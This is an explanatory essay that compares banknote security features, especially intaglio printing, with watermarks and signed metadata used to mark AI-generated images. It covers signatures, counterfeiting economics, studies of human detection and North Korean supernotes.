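# Banknote engraving as a model for provenance marks on AI-generated images

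## Why banknotes are proposed as a model for marking AI images

Provenance marks are signals that show where a digital file came from. A company can attach one to an image or hide it in the pixels, and software can read it later. AI companies mark the images their systems generate, and several camera makers offer marks for photographs. People who write about these marks sometimes compare them with the security features of paper money, because central banks have long kept banknotes hard to imitate even though everyone handles them.

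The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) compared AI output to banknotes in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, an essay published in The Atlantic that May. He was concerned with more than images. He feared AI systems that pass for human beings online, and he wanted the law to punish both the people who make them and the people who pass them on, as it does with counterfeit money. He wrote that states had kept counterfeit cash "merely in the nuisance category" for most people, and he proposed borrowing their method by having AI output carry a mark like the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that copiers and scanners recognise.

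Dennett thought computer scientists could make "almost indelible patterns" for AI output, and that the makers of phones, computers and televisions could install software that detects the pattern and interrupts the fake with a warning. People could still defeat the system, but he expected the expense to outweigh the benefit for nearly everyone, governments included. He also wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled a mark or passed on material that no longer carried one, and he wanted AI companies to be liable for misuse of their products without proof of negligence or intent. The computer scientist Philip Wadler (2023), in a blog post also titled *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, called the proposal sensible and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law.

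The pattern of small rings that Dennett picked serves only to stop copying. When someone lays a note on a copier, software in the machine detects the pattern and blocks the copy. The rings don't make a note harder to print, since any press that can print a banknote's background can print them. A convincing note is hard to print because of other features, above all intaglio, in which lines cut into a metal plate are printed under high pressure so that the ink stands up from the paper. The rings depend on the cooperation of the people who build copiers, while intaglio depends on forgers not having the press. Anyone who wants to borrow from banknotes has to decide which of these to borrow, and Dennett's phrase "exceedingly difficult and costly to overpower" arguably suits intaglio better than the rings.

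Few of the philosophers who replied discussed the mark itself. Commenters on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argued mostly about whether Dennett's own theory of mind allowed him to call an AI person counterfeit. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, did criticise the comparison with money. He doubted that counterfeit money had harmed society much. In his view, the main victim was the sovereign, who needed to collect taxes in the same currency he used to pay his bills, and counterfeits could even help trade where gold and silver coins were scarce. He also worried that fear of deception would push governments towards surveillance.

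In a comment on Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguished two crimes. Making coins of cheap metal destroys confidence in money. Making coins of proper metal outside the king's mint deprives the king of his revenue from minting, though the coins are as good as any others to the people who hold them. The ethicist John Danaher took up this distinction in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and wondered in passing how sustainable and effective digital watermarks would be.

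Worstall's distinction is more useful for images than either man recognized, because a provenance mark concerns only the mint, meaning the issuer of the file, and not whether the picture is honest. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that valid provenance data does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in whoever signed it. A photograph of a staged scene can carry a valid mark. Banknotes don't have this problem, because a note is genuine if it comes from the right issuer.

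### Hidden watermarks and signed metadata

One of the two main kinds of provenance mark is the hidden watermark, a signal in the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. It has little in common with the watermark in banknote paper besides the name. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a very simple version in its 2024 report on synthetic content. A computer stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, usually from 0 to 255, and a program can change the last binary digit of some of those numbers to encode a message. People cannot see the difference between 200 and 201, but a program that knows which pixels to check can read the message. Compressing or cropping the picture is enough to destroy this mark. Newer systems, such as Google's SynthID, use machine learning to embed and detect a sturdier pattern.

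The software that looks for the pattern, called the detector, gives probabilistic answers. It will miss some marked files and report a mark in some unmarked ones. The share of unmarked files it wrongly flags is its false positive rate. But a good hidden watermark stays with the picture. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the best ones can survive cropping, rotation and even a photograph of the picture.

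Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin, attached to the file and secured with a digital signature. The main example is Content Credentials, which follow the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. The record can name the camera or AI tool, the date, and later edits, which is far more than a watermark usually holds. But the record is not part of the image itself, so screenshots don't include it, and some social media sites delete it on upload. Young and colleagues therefore recommend using signed metadata and a hidden watermark together, with an identifying number in the watermark. If the record is missing, a checker can use that number to retrieve a stored copy.

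### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature begins with a hash, a fixed-length number that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, as Red Hat's *Digital Signatures* explains, and the signing software works on the hash instead of the whole file. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key (or signing key) that stays secret and a public key that can go to anyone. According to the Berkeley course text CS 161's *Digital Signatures*, the two keys are meant to let anyone check a signature that only the holder of the private key can produce.

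In a toy example, a picture has three pixels, with brightness 12, 7 and 19. Its hash is the remainder when their sum, 38, is divided by 33, which is 5. The camera signs the picture by raising the hash to the power of its private key, 7, and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Since $5^7 = 78{,}125$, the signature is 14. The public key is 3, together with the number 33. A viewer cubes the signature to get $14^3 = 2{,}744$, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 5, which matches the picture's hash. If somebody brightens the last pixel to 20, the hash becomes 6 but the old signature still gives 5, so the check fails.

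A forger without the private key can repair the damage only by finding a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33. In this toy case, a minute of trial and error is enough to find the answer, 30. Real keys of this type replace 33 with a number of more than six hundred digits, and no publicly known method can find the answer in a practical amount of time. Real hash functions are also much better than a sum, which stays the same if two pixels are swapped.

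A digital signature is harder to forge than anything on a banknote. Forging one means solving a hard computation, "not merely replicating an ink pattern", according to IEEE's *Digital signatures*. A fairly good imitation of engraved ink will fool a busy cashier, but a signature that is only almost correct fails verification. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says a signature's security depends almost entirely on how well its owner protects the private key. Anyone who copies the key can sign exactly as the owner does. Viewers also need to know whose public key they are using, so a trusted third party issues a certificate that ties the key to, say, a particular camera maker.

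Hidden watermarks usually lack this split between a secret key for making the mark and an open one for checking it. NIST points out that when a random secret key determines the pattern, the detector needs the same key, and publishing it could let anyone apply the mark. The company that applies the mark then has to keep the detector private or share it with a few trusted parties. Viewers therefore have to ask the company to check most hidden watermarks, whereas they can check a signature without asking the signer, just as a shopper can feel raised ink without asking the central bank.

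### Marking the genuine and labelling the synthetic

The comparison with money is older than AI images, but it originally concerned marks that identify genuine products. *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) introduces digital watermarks through the watermarks in currency paper and gives both the same purpose, which is to distinguish the owner's product from everything else. Banknote features mark a note as genuine, so forgers want to add them to their paper and honest holders have good reason to leave them alone.

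Unlike a banknote's security features, which identify genuine notes, a mark on AI output identifies synthetic content. A deceiver starts with a file that already carries the mark and mostly wants to remove it. Many honest people also want it removed, though they don't object to security features on banknotes. When the European Union's marking rules took effect in August 2026, the AI company Anthropic began to hide watermarks in text from its Claude models. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions, and that some of them feared readers would credit the AI with all of their work.

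A missing mark also means something different on a picture than on a banknote. A note without raised ink is suspect, because every genuine note is printed with it. A picture without an AI label may be a photograph, the output of a generator that never added a label, or a marked picture whose label someone has removed. Unlabeled generator output is hard to prevent. NIST observes that most watermarking happens in software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who has the code can usually switch it off without retraining anything.

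A signed photograph or video is much closer to the banknote, because the mark identifies the genuine article, its holder wants to keep it, and a deceiver has to acquire it. In an example from the ACLU of Florida, a bystander films a police officer using force, and the camera signs the file with a secret key that the manufacturer embedded in its chips. The bystander cuts out a part that would identify them, and the editing software signs a record of the cut. Viewers can then use the manufacturers' public keys to confirm that the video came from a camera and that nothing else has changed. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* compares such a signature to a "birth certificate".

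Young and colleagues expect attention to shift toward "certifying reality itself", which they call a priority as AI content multiplies. Researchers continue to tie signatures more closely to the scene being photographed. An ETH Zurich sensor, covered in PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), signs the image inside the sensor chip, whereas C2PA cameras sign it in the main processor.

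Signed photographs still differ from banknotes in two ways. First, a person can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake, which produces a false picture with a valid signature even though the key is safe. The proposal in *RealSeal* (2024) is meant to address this old trick. Second, central banks issue all banknotes, but almost all photographs in circulation have no signature, so a viewer can infer very little from a missing one. If signatures became common, viewers might start to distrust pictures without them, and Young and colleagues worry about what that would do to honest material such as a citizen's footage of an atrocity.

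### Copying, forging and removing

Copying a banknote is itself a crime. A note has value because its holder can spend it only once, so making even a perfect copy is theft from everyone else who uses the currency. Every copy is also a forgery, because the central bank did not issue it.

A copy of a digital file is identical to the original, so it has the same hash and its signature remains valid. The signer wants this, because if a news agency signs a photograph and a million people repost it, the mark needs to stay with each copy. The same is true of AI labels, so Young and colleagues ask social media platforms to preserve these records for their users. Unlike banknote engraving, a provenance mark can be as easy to copy as the picture, provided that nobody can move it to a different picture.

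Forging a mark means putting a valid mark on content it does not belong to. Signed metadata resists this because the signature fits only one hash. A hidden watermark is not tied to the content unless its designers build in such a link, and *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a forger can transfer the watermark from a single marked image to an unrelated one. Forgery matters even for AI labels, which most deceivers would rather remove. A politician could put an AI mark on an authentic photograph and dismiss it as fake. Such forgeries add to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit that dishonest people get from general doubt about evidence. A forger could also use a company's mark to blame it for vile material its model did not make. NIST warns that if false marks became common, people might stop paying attention to real ones.

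An attacker can sometimes deceive viewers without forging anything. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, the attacker uploads a real photograph to an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change, and the tool correctly signs the result as AI-modified. A careless checking service then shows viewers an AI label without indicating that the edit changed only a small part of the scene.

No shop would accept a banknote with its raised ink scraped off, but an AI image becomes more useful to a person who alters the file so that its mark can no longer be read. Taking a screenshot removes signed metadata. Hidden watermarks take more effort, but NIST cites a mathematical proof, supported by experiments, that adding noise to an image and then cleaning it with an AI model removes the watermark under any scheme that keeps the marked picture close to the original pixels. The proof does not cover schemes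 that build the mark into the generation process. These may hold up better, though researchers have found ways to remove at least one of them.

A deceiver can also remove one mark to forge another. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who generates an image, strips its record and watermark, and signs it with a certificate stolen from somebody's device, adding a claim that a camera took it. A checking service could catch this only if someone had noticed and reported the theft.

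## Engraved ink on a genuine banknote

To produce real raised ink, a forger needs a press, an engraved plate, special paper and ink, and enough help to run the operation without getting caught. Intaglio owes its reputation to that combination. Banknote printers have no single secret that would let a thief forge their notes, whereas one stolen key is enough to forge a company's signatures. It is less clear how much of the protection comes from the ink itself, because most forgers don't attempt it and most people don't check for it.

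### From the plate to the paper

In intaglio printing, the ink sits in grooves below the surface of the plate, whereas in most other kinds of printing it sits on the surface. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US paper money, describes the steps in *The Buck Starts Here*. Printers coat the engraved plate with thick ink and wipe the flat surface clean, leaving ink only in the grooves. They then press paper onto the plate so hard that the paper sinks into the grooves and pulls the ink out. The ink dries as small ridges, and the note feels "like fine sandpaper". The paper also keeps the shape of the plate, and an older bureau page, *Intaglio Printing*, described a note as slightly raised on the printed side and slightly indented on the other.

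Each of the bureau's intaglio presses weighs 57 tons and prints with up to 20 tons of force, which the bureau calls pressure. The pressure on the paper depends on the width of the strip the press squeezes at any moment. If the strip were 70 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide (invented dimensions), each square centimetre would bear about 260 kilograms, roughly a hundred times the pressure in a car tyre. A press can print 10,000 sheets an hour, with 32 or 50 notes to a sheet. The presses print the green backs first. These dry in a vault for three days before the presses add the black fronts, which take another three days to dry.

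According to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study of threats to US banknotes, the normal line is about 0.1 millimetres wide, with gaps of the same width. The smallest lettering is 0.2 millimetres tall and has lines half as wide. The ridges on a fresh note are up to about 0.06 millimetres high (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, 2020) and flatten as the note circulates.

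A scanner records how much red, green and blue light each point of a note reflects, but not the height of the ink. A printer then reproduces the scan as an almost flat film of ink in roughly the right colours. In 2006 the National Research Council similarly distinguished the picture on a note from its "non-image features". Home scanners and printers already had enough resolution to copy the picture, but they reproduced none of the non-image features. Fine lines had therefore lost much of their value against counterfeiting by then, while the raised ink had kept its value.

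A scan does retain an indirect trace of the relief, because ink from a groove leaves lines with unusually steep edges. Keesing Technologies' *Renaissance of intaglio*, an article by an engineer who had worked for a maker of banknote presses, describes a test of software that looks for those edges. The testers scanned 900 small patches from versions of one specimen note. A third of the patches came from intaglio prints and the rest from offset prints, which lay ink flat on the paper. The software told the two apart every time, even when the testers had made the offset prints from the original design data. Having the design was therefore no help without the press, whereas a forger with a stolen signing key meets no such obstacle. A perfect score on one specimen doesn't establish much about worn notes in a shop, but the test separates the effect of the printing process from that of the design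 information better than anything else in this literature.

### Engraving by hand and by computer

For most of the history of paper money, the plate was the hardest thing to make. The National Archives' *Engraving, Inking, Trimming* (2016) describes how the bureau's engravers cut designs into soft steel by hand and by lathe in 1914. One group specialised in lettering and another in portraits and scenes, and nobody engraved a whole note on one piece of steel. A forger working alone would therefore have had to match the work of several specialists. The bureau hardened the separate pieces, combined them and transferred the result to a printing plate.

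Some engravers doubted that a machine could do this. In *U.S. Banknotes*, an archived page about the bureau's craftspeople, the letter engraver March said that the work "requires an eye and experience" and that there was too much of a human element in it. But Giori, Dauw and colleagues (2003), in a patent filing for the press maker KBA-NotaSys, wrote that engraving a portrait by hand took a highly skilled person months, and they aimed to have a computer-controlled tool do it instead.

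Computers have since taken over much of the work. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Intaglio* reports that the bank's plates used to be engraved by hand and are now grown in a chemical bath with the help of computer technology. US engravers combine traditional and digital tools. This change arguably weakens the skill barrier, because a thief could copy a design stored as a computer file. But a forger would still have to turn the file into a metal plate and print from it on a press, and the Keesing test suggests that forgers don't get far without doing so.

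### The barriers to forging a note

Control of the press is the oldest of the barriers that remain. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) traces it to the 1860s, when the US government first tried to stop counterfeiting by using printing processes that few people could access. Central banks are not the only organizations with banknote presses, since printers also use intaglio for parts of passports. The barrier therefore depends on how well the few companies and agencies that have such presses guard them.

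The materials are a separate barrier because forgers cannot choose among suppliers. Crane Currency, in Dalton, Massachusetts, makes the paper for US notes specifically for the bureau. In 2006 the National Research Council reported that all the ink also came from one firm, SICPA of Lausanne, which supplied security inks for more than 85% of the world's banknotes. The bureau now says that it formulates and blends the inks itself, so the arrangement may have changed, or the two accounts may describe different stages of the work. A single supplier is easy to monitor, but everyone who relies on it depends on the same safeguards.

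Criminal law backs up the other barriers. Nobody but the bureau may possess the paper, and possessing counterfeit notes is itself a crime. The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, put its conviction rate above 90% in 2005. Although the law doesn't make a note harder to print, it makes every other step riskier, including buying supplies and hiring people.

These barriers stop different kinds of counterfeiters, which the National Research Council sorted into five classes in a 2007 study. Primitive counterfeiters alter genuine notes by hand and matter little. Opportunists are typically young adults, with a median age of perhaps 18, who print a few notes on home equipment and spend them personally. Petty criminals use much the same equipment but intend to continue, sometimes for years. Professional criminals include trained printers, make large quantities of notes and pass them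 through criminal networks. State-sponsored counterfeiters have the resources to use the same intaglio process as the genuine printer, and the council put the so-called supernotes in this class.

The Secret Service's figures for fiscal year 2005 show how much each group contributed. They cover only the counterfeits that somebody found.

| How the notes were printed | Main class | Passed in the US | Passed abroad | Seized before passing |
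|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and office printers and copiers | Opportunists, petty criminals | $31.3 million | under $0.1 million | $7.4 million |
| Offset presses | Professional criminals | $23.5 million | $0.8 million | $22.1 million |
| Intaglio presses | State-sponsored | $1.4 million | $3.9 million | $5.6 million |

Counterfeiters without an intaglio press made more than 90% of the fake money passed, by value. They left out the raised ink or imitated it, and people accepted the notes anyway. Counterfeiting was also coming to require less skill. Under 20% of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down in 1995 used digital equipment, compared with 93% in fiscal year 2001.

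The council concluded in 2006 that a dedicated counterfeiter could imitate any security feature on any country's notes and pass the result. In 2007 it judged that the existing US features did not significantly deter professional or state counterfeiters, and that police work was the real defence against both. If every feature can be imitated by somebody, intaglio is best judged by how much it adds to a forger's costs.

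### What each forgery costs

A forger pays some costs once, such as equipment and training, and others for every note, such as paper and ink. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $N$ the number of notes and $m$ the marginal cost of one more, then each forgery costs

$$\frac{F}{N} + m.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A forger with a proper press spends $1,000,000 to get started and $2 on each note. Each note costs her $1,002 if she makes 1,000, $12 if she makes 100,000, and $3 if she makes a million. A forger with home equipment spends $500 to get started and $1 on each note, so a batch of only 100 costs him $6 per note.

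What a forger earns depends on how many people accept the notes. Suppose both make $20 notes and half of them pass, so that the average note brings in $10. The home forger breaks even after 56 notes, while the forger with the press needs 125,000. Now suppose that people become more careful and only one note in ten passes. The average note brings in $2. The home forger can still break even, after 500 notes, but the other forger's income per note only just covers her marginal cost, and she never recovers the million however many she prints. (The example is unfair to her, because a better note should pass more often, and that is the whole reason to buy the press.)

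A high fixed cost therefore deters in two ways. It keeps out people who only want a little money, and it pushes everyone else into large runs, which need storage, couriers and accomplices that police can find. The 2005 figures fit this. The authorities seized about 48% by value of the known counterfeits from offset presses before anyone passed them, against 19% of those from home and office machines. To deter professional criminals, the National Research Council advised "raising the stakes" with features that require a substantial investment to reproduce. For opportunists, it recommended features that a reflected image cannot capture. Raised ink is one such feature.

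The formula also applies to digital files, but with a different $m$. Copying a forged picture costs nothing and takes up no space, so a forger can spread the fixed cost of a stolen key over any number of files without keeping a physical stock that could be seized.

### A model of counterfeits in circulation

A note can resist counterfeiting by being hard to imitate or by being easy to check. In a 2007 study, the National Research Council tried to work out which matters more by modeling the path of counterfeit money from printing to removal from circulation.

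Suppose forgers produce counterfeits worth $\rho$ each year, and police seize counterfeits worth $c$ from the forgers' stockpiles. If the stockpiles stay constant, the forgers try to pass the remaining $\rho - c$. If people accept a fraction $s$ of the counterfeits they are offered, then $s(\rho - c)$ enters circulation each year.

Counterfeits leave circulation in two ways. Banks find and withdraw them at a rate $\beta$. Holders also offer each note to somebody else $\theta$ times a year on average, and each time there is a chance of $1 - s$ that the recipient spots it and either reports it or keeps it. If the value in circulation is $y$, the outflow is $y$ times $\beta + \theta(1-s)$. In the steady state the inflow equals the outflow, so

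$$y = \frac{s(\rho - c)}{\beta + \theta(1 - s)}.$$

In Appendix E, the National Research Council writes the removal rate as $(h + r)\theta + \beta$, where $h$ is the fraction of offered notes that recipients keep and $r$ is the fraction they report. Since $h + r$ is the fraction that people don't accept, it equals $1 - s$, and the two expressions are the same.

The council then compared some hypothetical features. It assumed that each counterfeit changes hands about once a week ($\theta = 50$) and that a bank would catch it after about a month ($\beta = 10$). It also assumed that police seize a constant share of what forgers print, so the seizures cancel out. The production score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a feature is very easy to imitate.

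| Feature | Production $\rho$ | Share accepted $s$ | $s \times \rho$ | Removal rate | Counterfeits in circulation, first feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to imitate, easy to check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 55 | 1 |
| Middling at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 35 | 4.4 |
| Hard to imitate, hard to check | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 15 | 3.7 |
| Hard to imitate, easy to check | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 55 | 0.1 |

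The first and third features let the same value of counterfeits into circulation, because the product of 0.9 and 0.1 is the same in both cases. But a fake that nine people in ten recognise survives for about a week, while one that only one in ten recognise survives for more than three weeks. The feature that is easy to check is therefore about 3.7 times (55/15) as effective. The council called it three times as effective, working from amounts it had rounded to 0.02 and 0.06. (Those printed amounts are ten times what the formula gives for these inputs, but the error is the same for every feature and doesn't affect the comparison.) A feature that is only moderately easy to check and moderately hard to copy does worst.

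Acceptance affects the number of counterfeits in circulation more than production does, because $s$ appears twice in the formula. Halving production always halves that number, but halving the share accepted, say from 0.8 to 0.4, cuts it to a quarter, since fewer get in and those that do are caught sooner.

None of these inputs came from data. The committee said it had no suitable data, urged the bureau to run large experiments to get some, and warned against using such a simple model to set policy. The model also treats the first time a counterfeit is spent like any later time, and it assumes that banks never miss a fake.

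The result also depends heavily on how often counterfeits change hands. If people offered each one 5 times a year instead of 50, the advantage of the feature that is easy to check would shrink from 3.7 to about 1.4. That is a realistic worry in some places. In *Banknote design for retailers and public*, a study for the Dutch central bank, de Heij (2010) expected a fake €50 note to be good for only one payment, with the retailer bearing the loss. With so few later payments, alert customers can add little, and detection depends on the first cashier.

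The council kept only proposed features that were excellent at deterring at least one class of counterfeiter and easy for at least one type of user to verify. Raised ink looks like a good candidate on both counts because people can check it without equipment, but that depends on their noticing it.

### Whether people check their notes

People mostly don't check banknotes on purpose. In a survey of Dutch people cited by van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 70% said they had not consciously checked a banknote in the previous five years. De Heij concluded that the public is unwilling to verify notes in daily life. The typical person receives one or two a day, mostly from cash machines and shops that they trust. Shops have more reason to be vigilant, since a retailer receives around 120 notes a day, but a cashier has perhaps two seconds for each and doesn't want an argument with the customer.

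Trust in banknotes seems to depend little on how many counterfeits there are. De Heij compared Canada, where the counterfeiting rate fell from 470 per million notes in 2004 to 100 in 2009, with the euro area, where it rose from 49 in 2007 to 67 in 2009. Public confidence stayed roughly flat in both. Dutch consumers greatly overestimated the number of counterfeits but still accepted notes without checking them.

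Experiments show that people can spot counterfeits much better when asked to look for them. Van der Horst, of the Dutch central bank, and Snell and Theeuwes, psychologists at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, mixed 20 counterfeits from the bank's store with 40 genuine notes and asked members of the public to sort them. Some participants saw pictures on a screen, some handled the notes blindfolded, and some could both see and feel them.

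The researchers scored people with $d'$, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

$$d' = z(\text{share of fakes caught}) - z(\text{share of genuine notes wrongly rejected})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, and Raymond, an earlier researcher, proposed 1.25 as a reasonably good score for banknotes. Someone who scores 1.25 and makes both kinds of mistake equally often gets about 73% of notes right.

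Blindfolded members of the public did badly by touch alone, scoring 0.58 after about a second with a note, which on the same assumption is about 61% right. People who could see and feel the note scored about 1.8 after a second and 2.4 when they could take up to ten, or roughly 82% and 88%. *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020), a summary by the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, of its own research, cites this as evidence against the common belief that you can always feel a fake.

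That may underrate raised ink. Only 15 members of the public took the touch test, and in one second they had almost no chance to run a finger over the surface, which people need to do to sense very fine texture. Earlier studies cited by van der Horst and colleagues disagree. Raymond found that touch worked better than sight, but she used specially printed notes that differed in their intaglio, and her participants had learned what to expect. Klein, Gadbois and Christie tested Canadian notes and found the opposite, with detection rates of 87% by sight, 74% by touch and 92% with both. Raised ink seems to help people who are already looking at a note but to be unreliable by itself.

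People detected counterfeits fairly well in larger tests with ordinary handling. In *Does Banknote Quality Affect Counterfeit Detection?* (2016), van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues had 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in Germany and the Netherlands each sort 200 notes, 20 of them counterfeit. According to CashEssentials' summary of the study, untrained consumers found 79% of the counterfeits and cashiers found 88%.

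In all these tests, people were told to look for counterfeits and saw plenty of them. In visual search studies, observers miss targets more than four times as often when 1% of items are targets as when half are, and counterfeits make up far less than 1% of notes in circulation. Mitchell, in *Banknote Security*, describes an online experiment in which 422 people saw pictures of notes for one second each. Half the notes were always fake, but the researchers told people that the share was lower in some batches and higher in others. People did worse when they believed that fakes were scarcer, and the best detection score was only 54%.

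Because fakes are rare, checking notes carefully is also a poor use of time. In *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication*, 26 British adults judged £5 notes by sight and rejected 65.4% of the fakes, but they also rejected 14.5% of the genuine notes. If shoppers were that suspicious and 14 notes in every million were fake, they would refuse about 9 fakes and 145,000 genuine notes per million. Shops couldn't operate that way, so people set a much laxer standard and let some fakes through. Software that looks for a rare mark among millions of images has the same problem with false positives.

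Forgers have noticed that the public pays little attention to security features. De Heij described a vicious circle in which the public stops paying attention, counterfeiters settle for poorer imitations of the features meant for the public, and central banks respond by announcing that fakes are easy to spot. Mitchell reports that by August 2020 Germany's central bank had seen a marked increase in counterfeits that made no attempt to mimic the security features. The Dutch central bank had noticed a growing share of low-quality fakes that spring. Such notes pass because their colour and size are close enough for recipients who aren't interested in checking them. Intaglio helps against them only if someone touches the note and cares whether it is genuine.

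Some of that noticing happens without a deliberate check. In a Dutch field study, mystery shoppers paid in 30 shops with genuine notes that the researchers had altered to look suspicious, and about half the retailers tested the notes with their fingertips. People also tend to look more closely at a note that feels odd. Surveys of conscious checking don't measure this habit, so they probably understate how much raised ink contributes.

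### Counterfeit rates

Even so, counterfeits are rare. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that authorities withdrew about 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before. That was 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the euro began. About 80% were €20 or €50 notes. Most were easy to detect, according to the bank, with no security features or only very poor imitations.

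Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, put the likely figure at about one counterfeit for every 80,000 genuine US notes, and at most one in 40,000. An official estimate in 2006 was one in 10,000. Judson's likely figure, 12.5 per million, is similar to the European one, but the European figure counts fakes withdrawn over a year, while Judson estimated how many were in circulation in the US at one time.

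Both kinds of rate may understate how common counterfeits are among the notes people use. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* points out that the usual calculation divides by all the notes in circulation, including those that nobody spends. The European Central Bank estimated in 2010 that people hoarded about two thirds of euro notes by value. If only a third of the notes were in daily use and all the fakes were among them, the rate among those notes would be 42 per million instead of 14, which is still low.

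It is hard to say how much of this success is due to intaglio. Judson attributed the decline in the US at least partly to the spread of notes with better security features and to public education, but did not separate the effects of individual features. Banks' counting machines also catch nearly every fake that reaches them, and police seize many others before anyone spends them. Vending machines and similar readers contribute less, since they usually return a rejected note to the customer, who can try it elsewhere. The best evidence that touch helps is that the first person to detect a supernote, the hardest kind of counterfeit to spot, was an experienced cash handler who thought it felt wrong.

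## Counterfeits made with the genuine printing process

In 1989, a false $100 bill that felt wrong turned up in Manila. The Philippine Star's *Dollar counterfeiters using RP as transit point* (2006) credits a cashier at the Philippine central bank with this first recorded detection of a supernote. Supernotes, also called superdollars, are a family of very good counterfeits whose makers had an intaglio press, which other forgers lack. In Portugal in 1925, a group of swindlers without a press of their own persuaded the printer of the genuine notes to print more.

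The odd feel of the Manila note may have come from the paper rather than the ink. An official quoted in The Philippine Star said that supernote makers usually copied US printing methods but did not have the same security paper. If the paper revealed the counterfeit, controlling paper helped more in this case than controlling presses.

### The quality and number of supernotes

In its 2007 study, the National Research Council reported that some state-sponsored forgers make their own watermarked paper with coloured threads, mix their own special inks and engrave the picture from scratch. They may also add hidden marks to tell their notes from real ones. These notes would fool most cash handlers and some machines, but the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service can still identify them.

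Sources disagree about whether the superdollar was an intaglio print. GAO's *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad* (1996), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, groups it with counterfeits from offset presses. The Secret Service's later data list foreign intaglio notes separately and link them to state-sponsored forgers. These data are better evidence, because the auditors had little access to the investigation and relied mostly on a congressional task force for their account of the superdollar.

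Nanto's 2009 report for the US Congress, *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency*, put the supernotes detected in circulation at $45 million or more, or at least 450,000 notes, over about twenty years. Genuine $100 notes in circulation were worth $625 billion at the end of 2008, so 450,000 supernotes would have made up about one in 14,000 even if all of them had still been in use. Estimates of the forgers' income, at $15 million to $25 million a year, are much higher than the detections suggest. Either most supernotes escaped notice or the estimates are too high, and the public evidence doesn't settle which.

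Some buyers knowingly bought supernotes. A South Korean reporter who visited the Chinese border town of Dandong in 2006 wrote that ordinary good fakes sold for about 40% of face value, while a $100 supernote cost $60 to $70. Merchants inside North Korea reportedly used supernotes as money at about $70 each, because a $1,000 purchase took some 600 of the largest North Korean banknotes.

These prices suggest that intaglio added roughly $20 to $30 to the wholesale price of each forged note. If the plant cost $10 million (an invented figure), the forger would have to sell about 400,000 supernotes before the extra income paid for it. A criminal gang would probably do better with an offset press, but a government might still choose intaglio, particularly if it also wanted to damage the dollar.

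### Where the forgers passed their notes

Supernotes were a small part of the counterfeiting problem in the United States and most of it elsewhere. The table gives the Secret Service's figures for fiscal 2005 as percentages. Known counterfeits are the notes that forgers passed plus those that police seized before they could be passed.

| How the notes were printed | Share of value passed in the US | Share of value passed abroad | Known counterfeits seized before passing, US | Known counterfeits seized before passing, abroad |
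|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and office printers and copiers | 55.7% | 0.8% | 18% | 94% |
| Offset presses | 41.8% | 17.1% | 11% | 96% |
| Intaglio presses | 2.5% | 82.1% | 78% | 12% |

In 2006, the National Research Council attributed the contrast to cash handlers abroad, who generally screened dollars more closely than Americans did, so forgers there needed better notes. GAO had found the same habit ten years earlier in Europe, where most tellers relied on sight and touch, and Hungarian banks charged tellers for every counterfeit they accepted.

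Foreign offset printers passed about 28 times as much counterfeit money in the US as abroad, although they worked abroad. Supernote makers passed nearly three times as much abroad as in the US.

The need for a banknote press stopped nearly everyone who didn't have one, but only where people checked the notes. It did not stop forgers who could get a press, including governments.

The 82% needs some caution because it is a large share of a small sum. Forgers passed only $4.8 million abroad that year, and the council warned that nobody measured this total reliably. If a teller abroad refused a poor fake and handed it back, it was never counted. GAO had also noted that the Secret Service's foreign numbers partly reflected where its agents worked, and that very good fakes were the most likely to go unreported. The seizure rates are also uneven. Two undercover operations that ended in August 2005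 netted about $4 million in supernotes, according to Nanto, which may account for much of the 78% in the table. The offset notes that police seized abroad may well have been meant for the American market.

### The dispute over who printed the supernotes

The US government blames North Korea for the superdollars. In the early 1990s, a task force of House Republicans had instead alleged that a Middle Eastern government was printing them on state-owned presses to support terrorism. The Treasury found the evidence for these claims inconclusive.

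The evidence that North Koreans passed the notes is fairly strong, and Nanto treated the claim as confirmed. In 1994, for example, Macao authorities arrested North Korean trading executives with diplomatic passports for depositing $250,000 in counterfeit notes. US prosecutors later charged several people, including the Irish politician Sean Garland, with distributing supernotes, and accused Garland of working with elements of the North Korean government.

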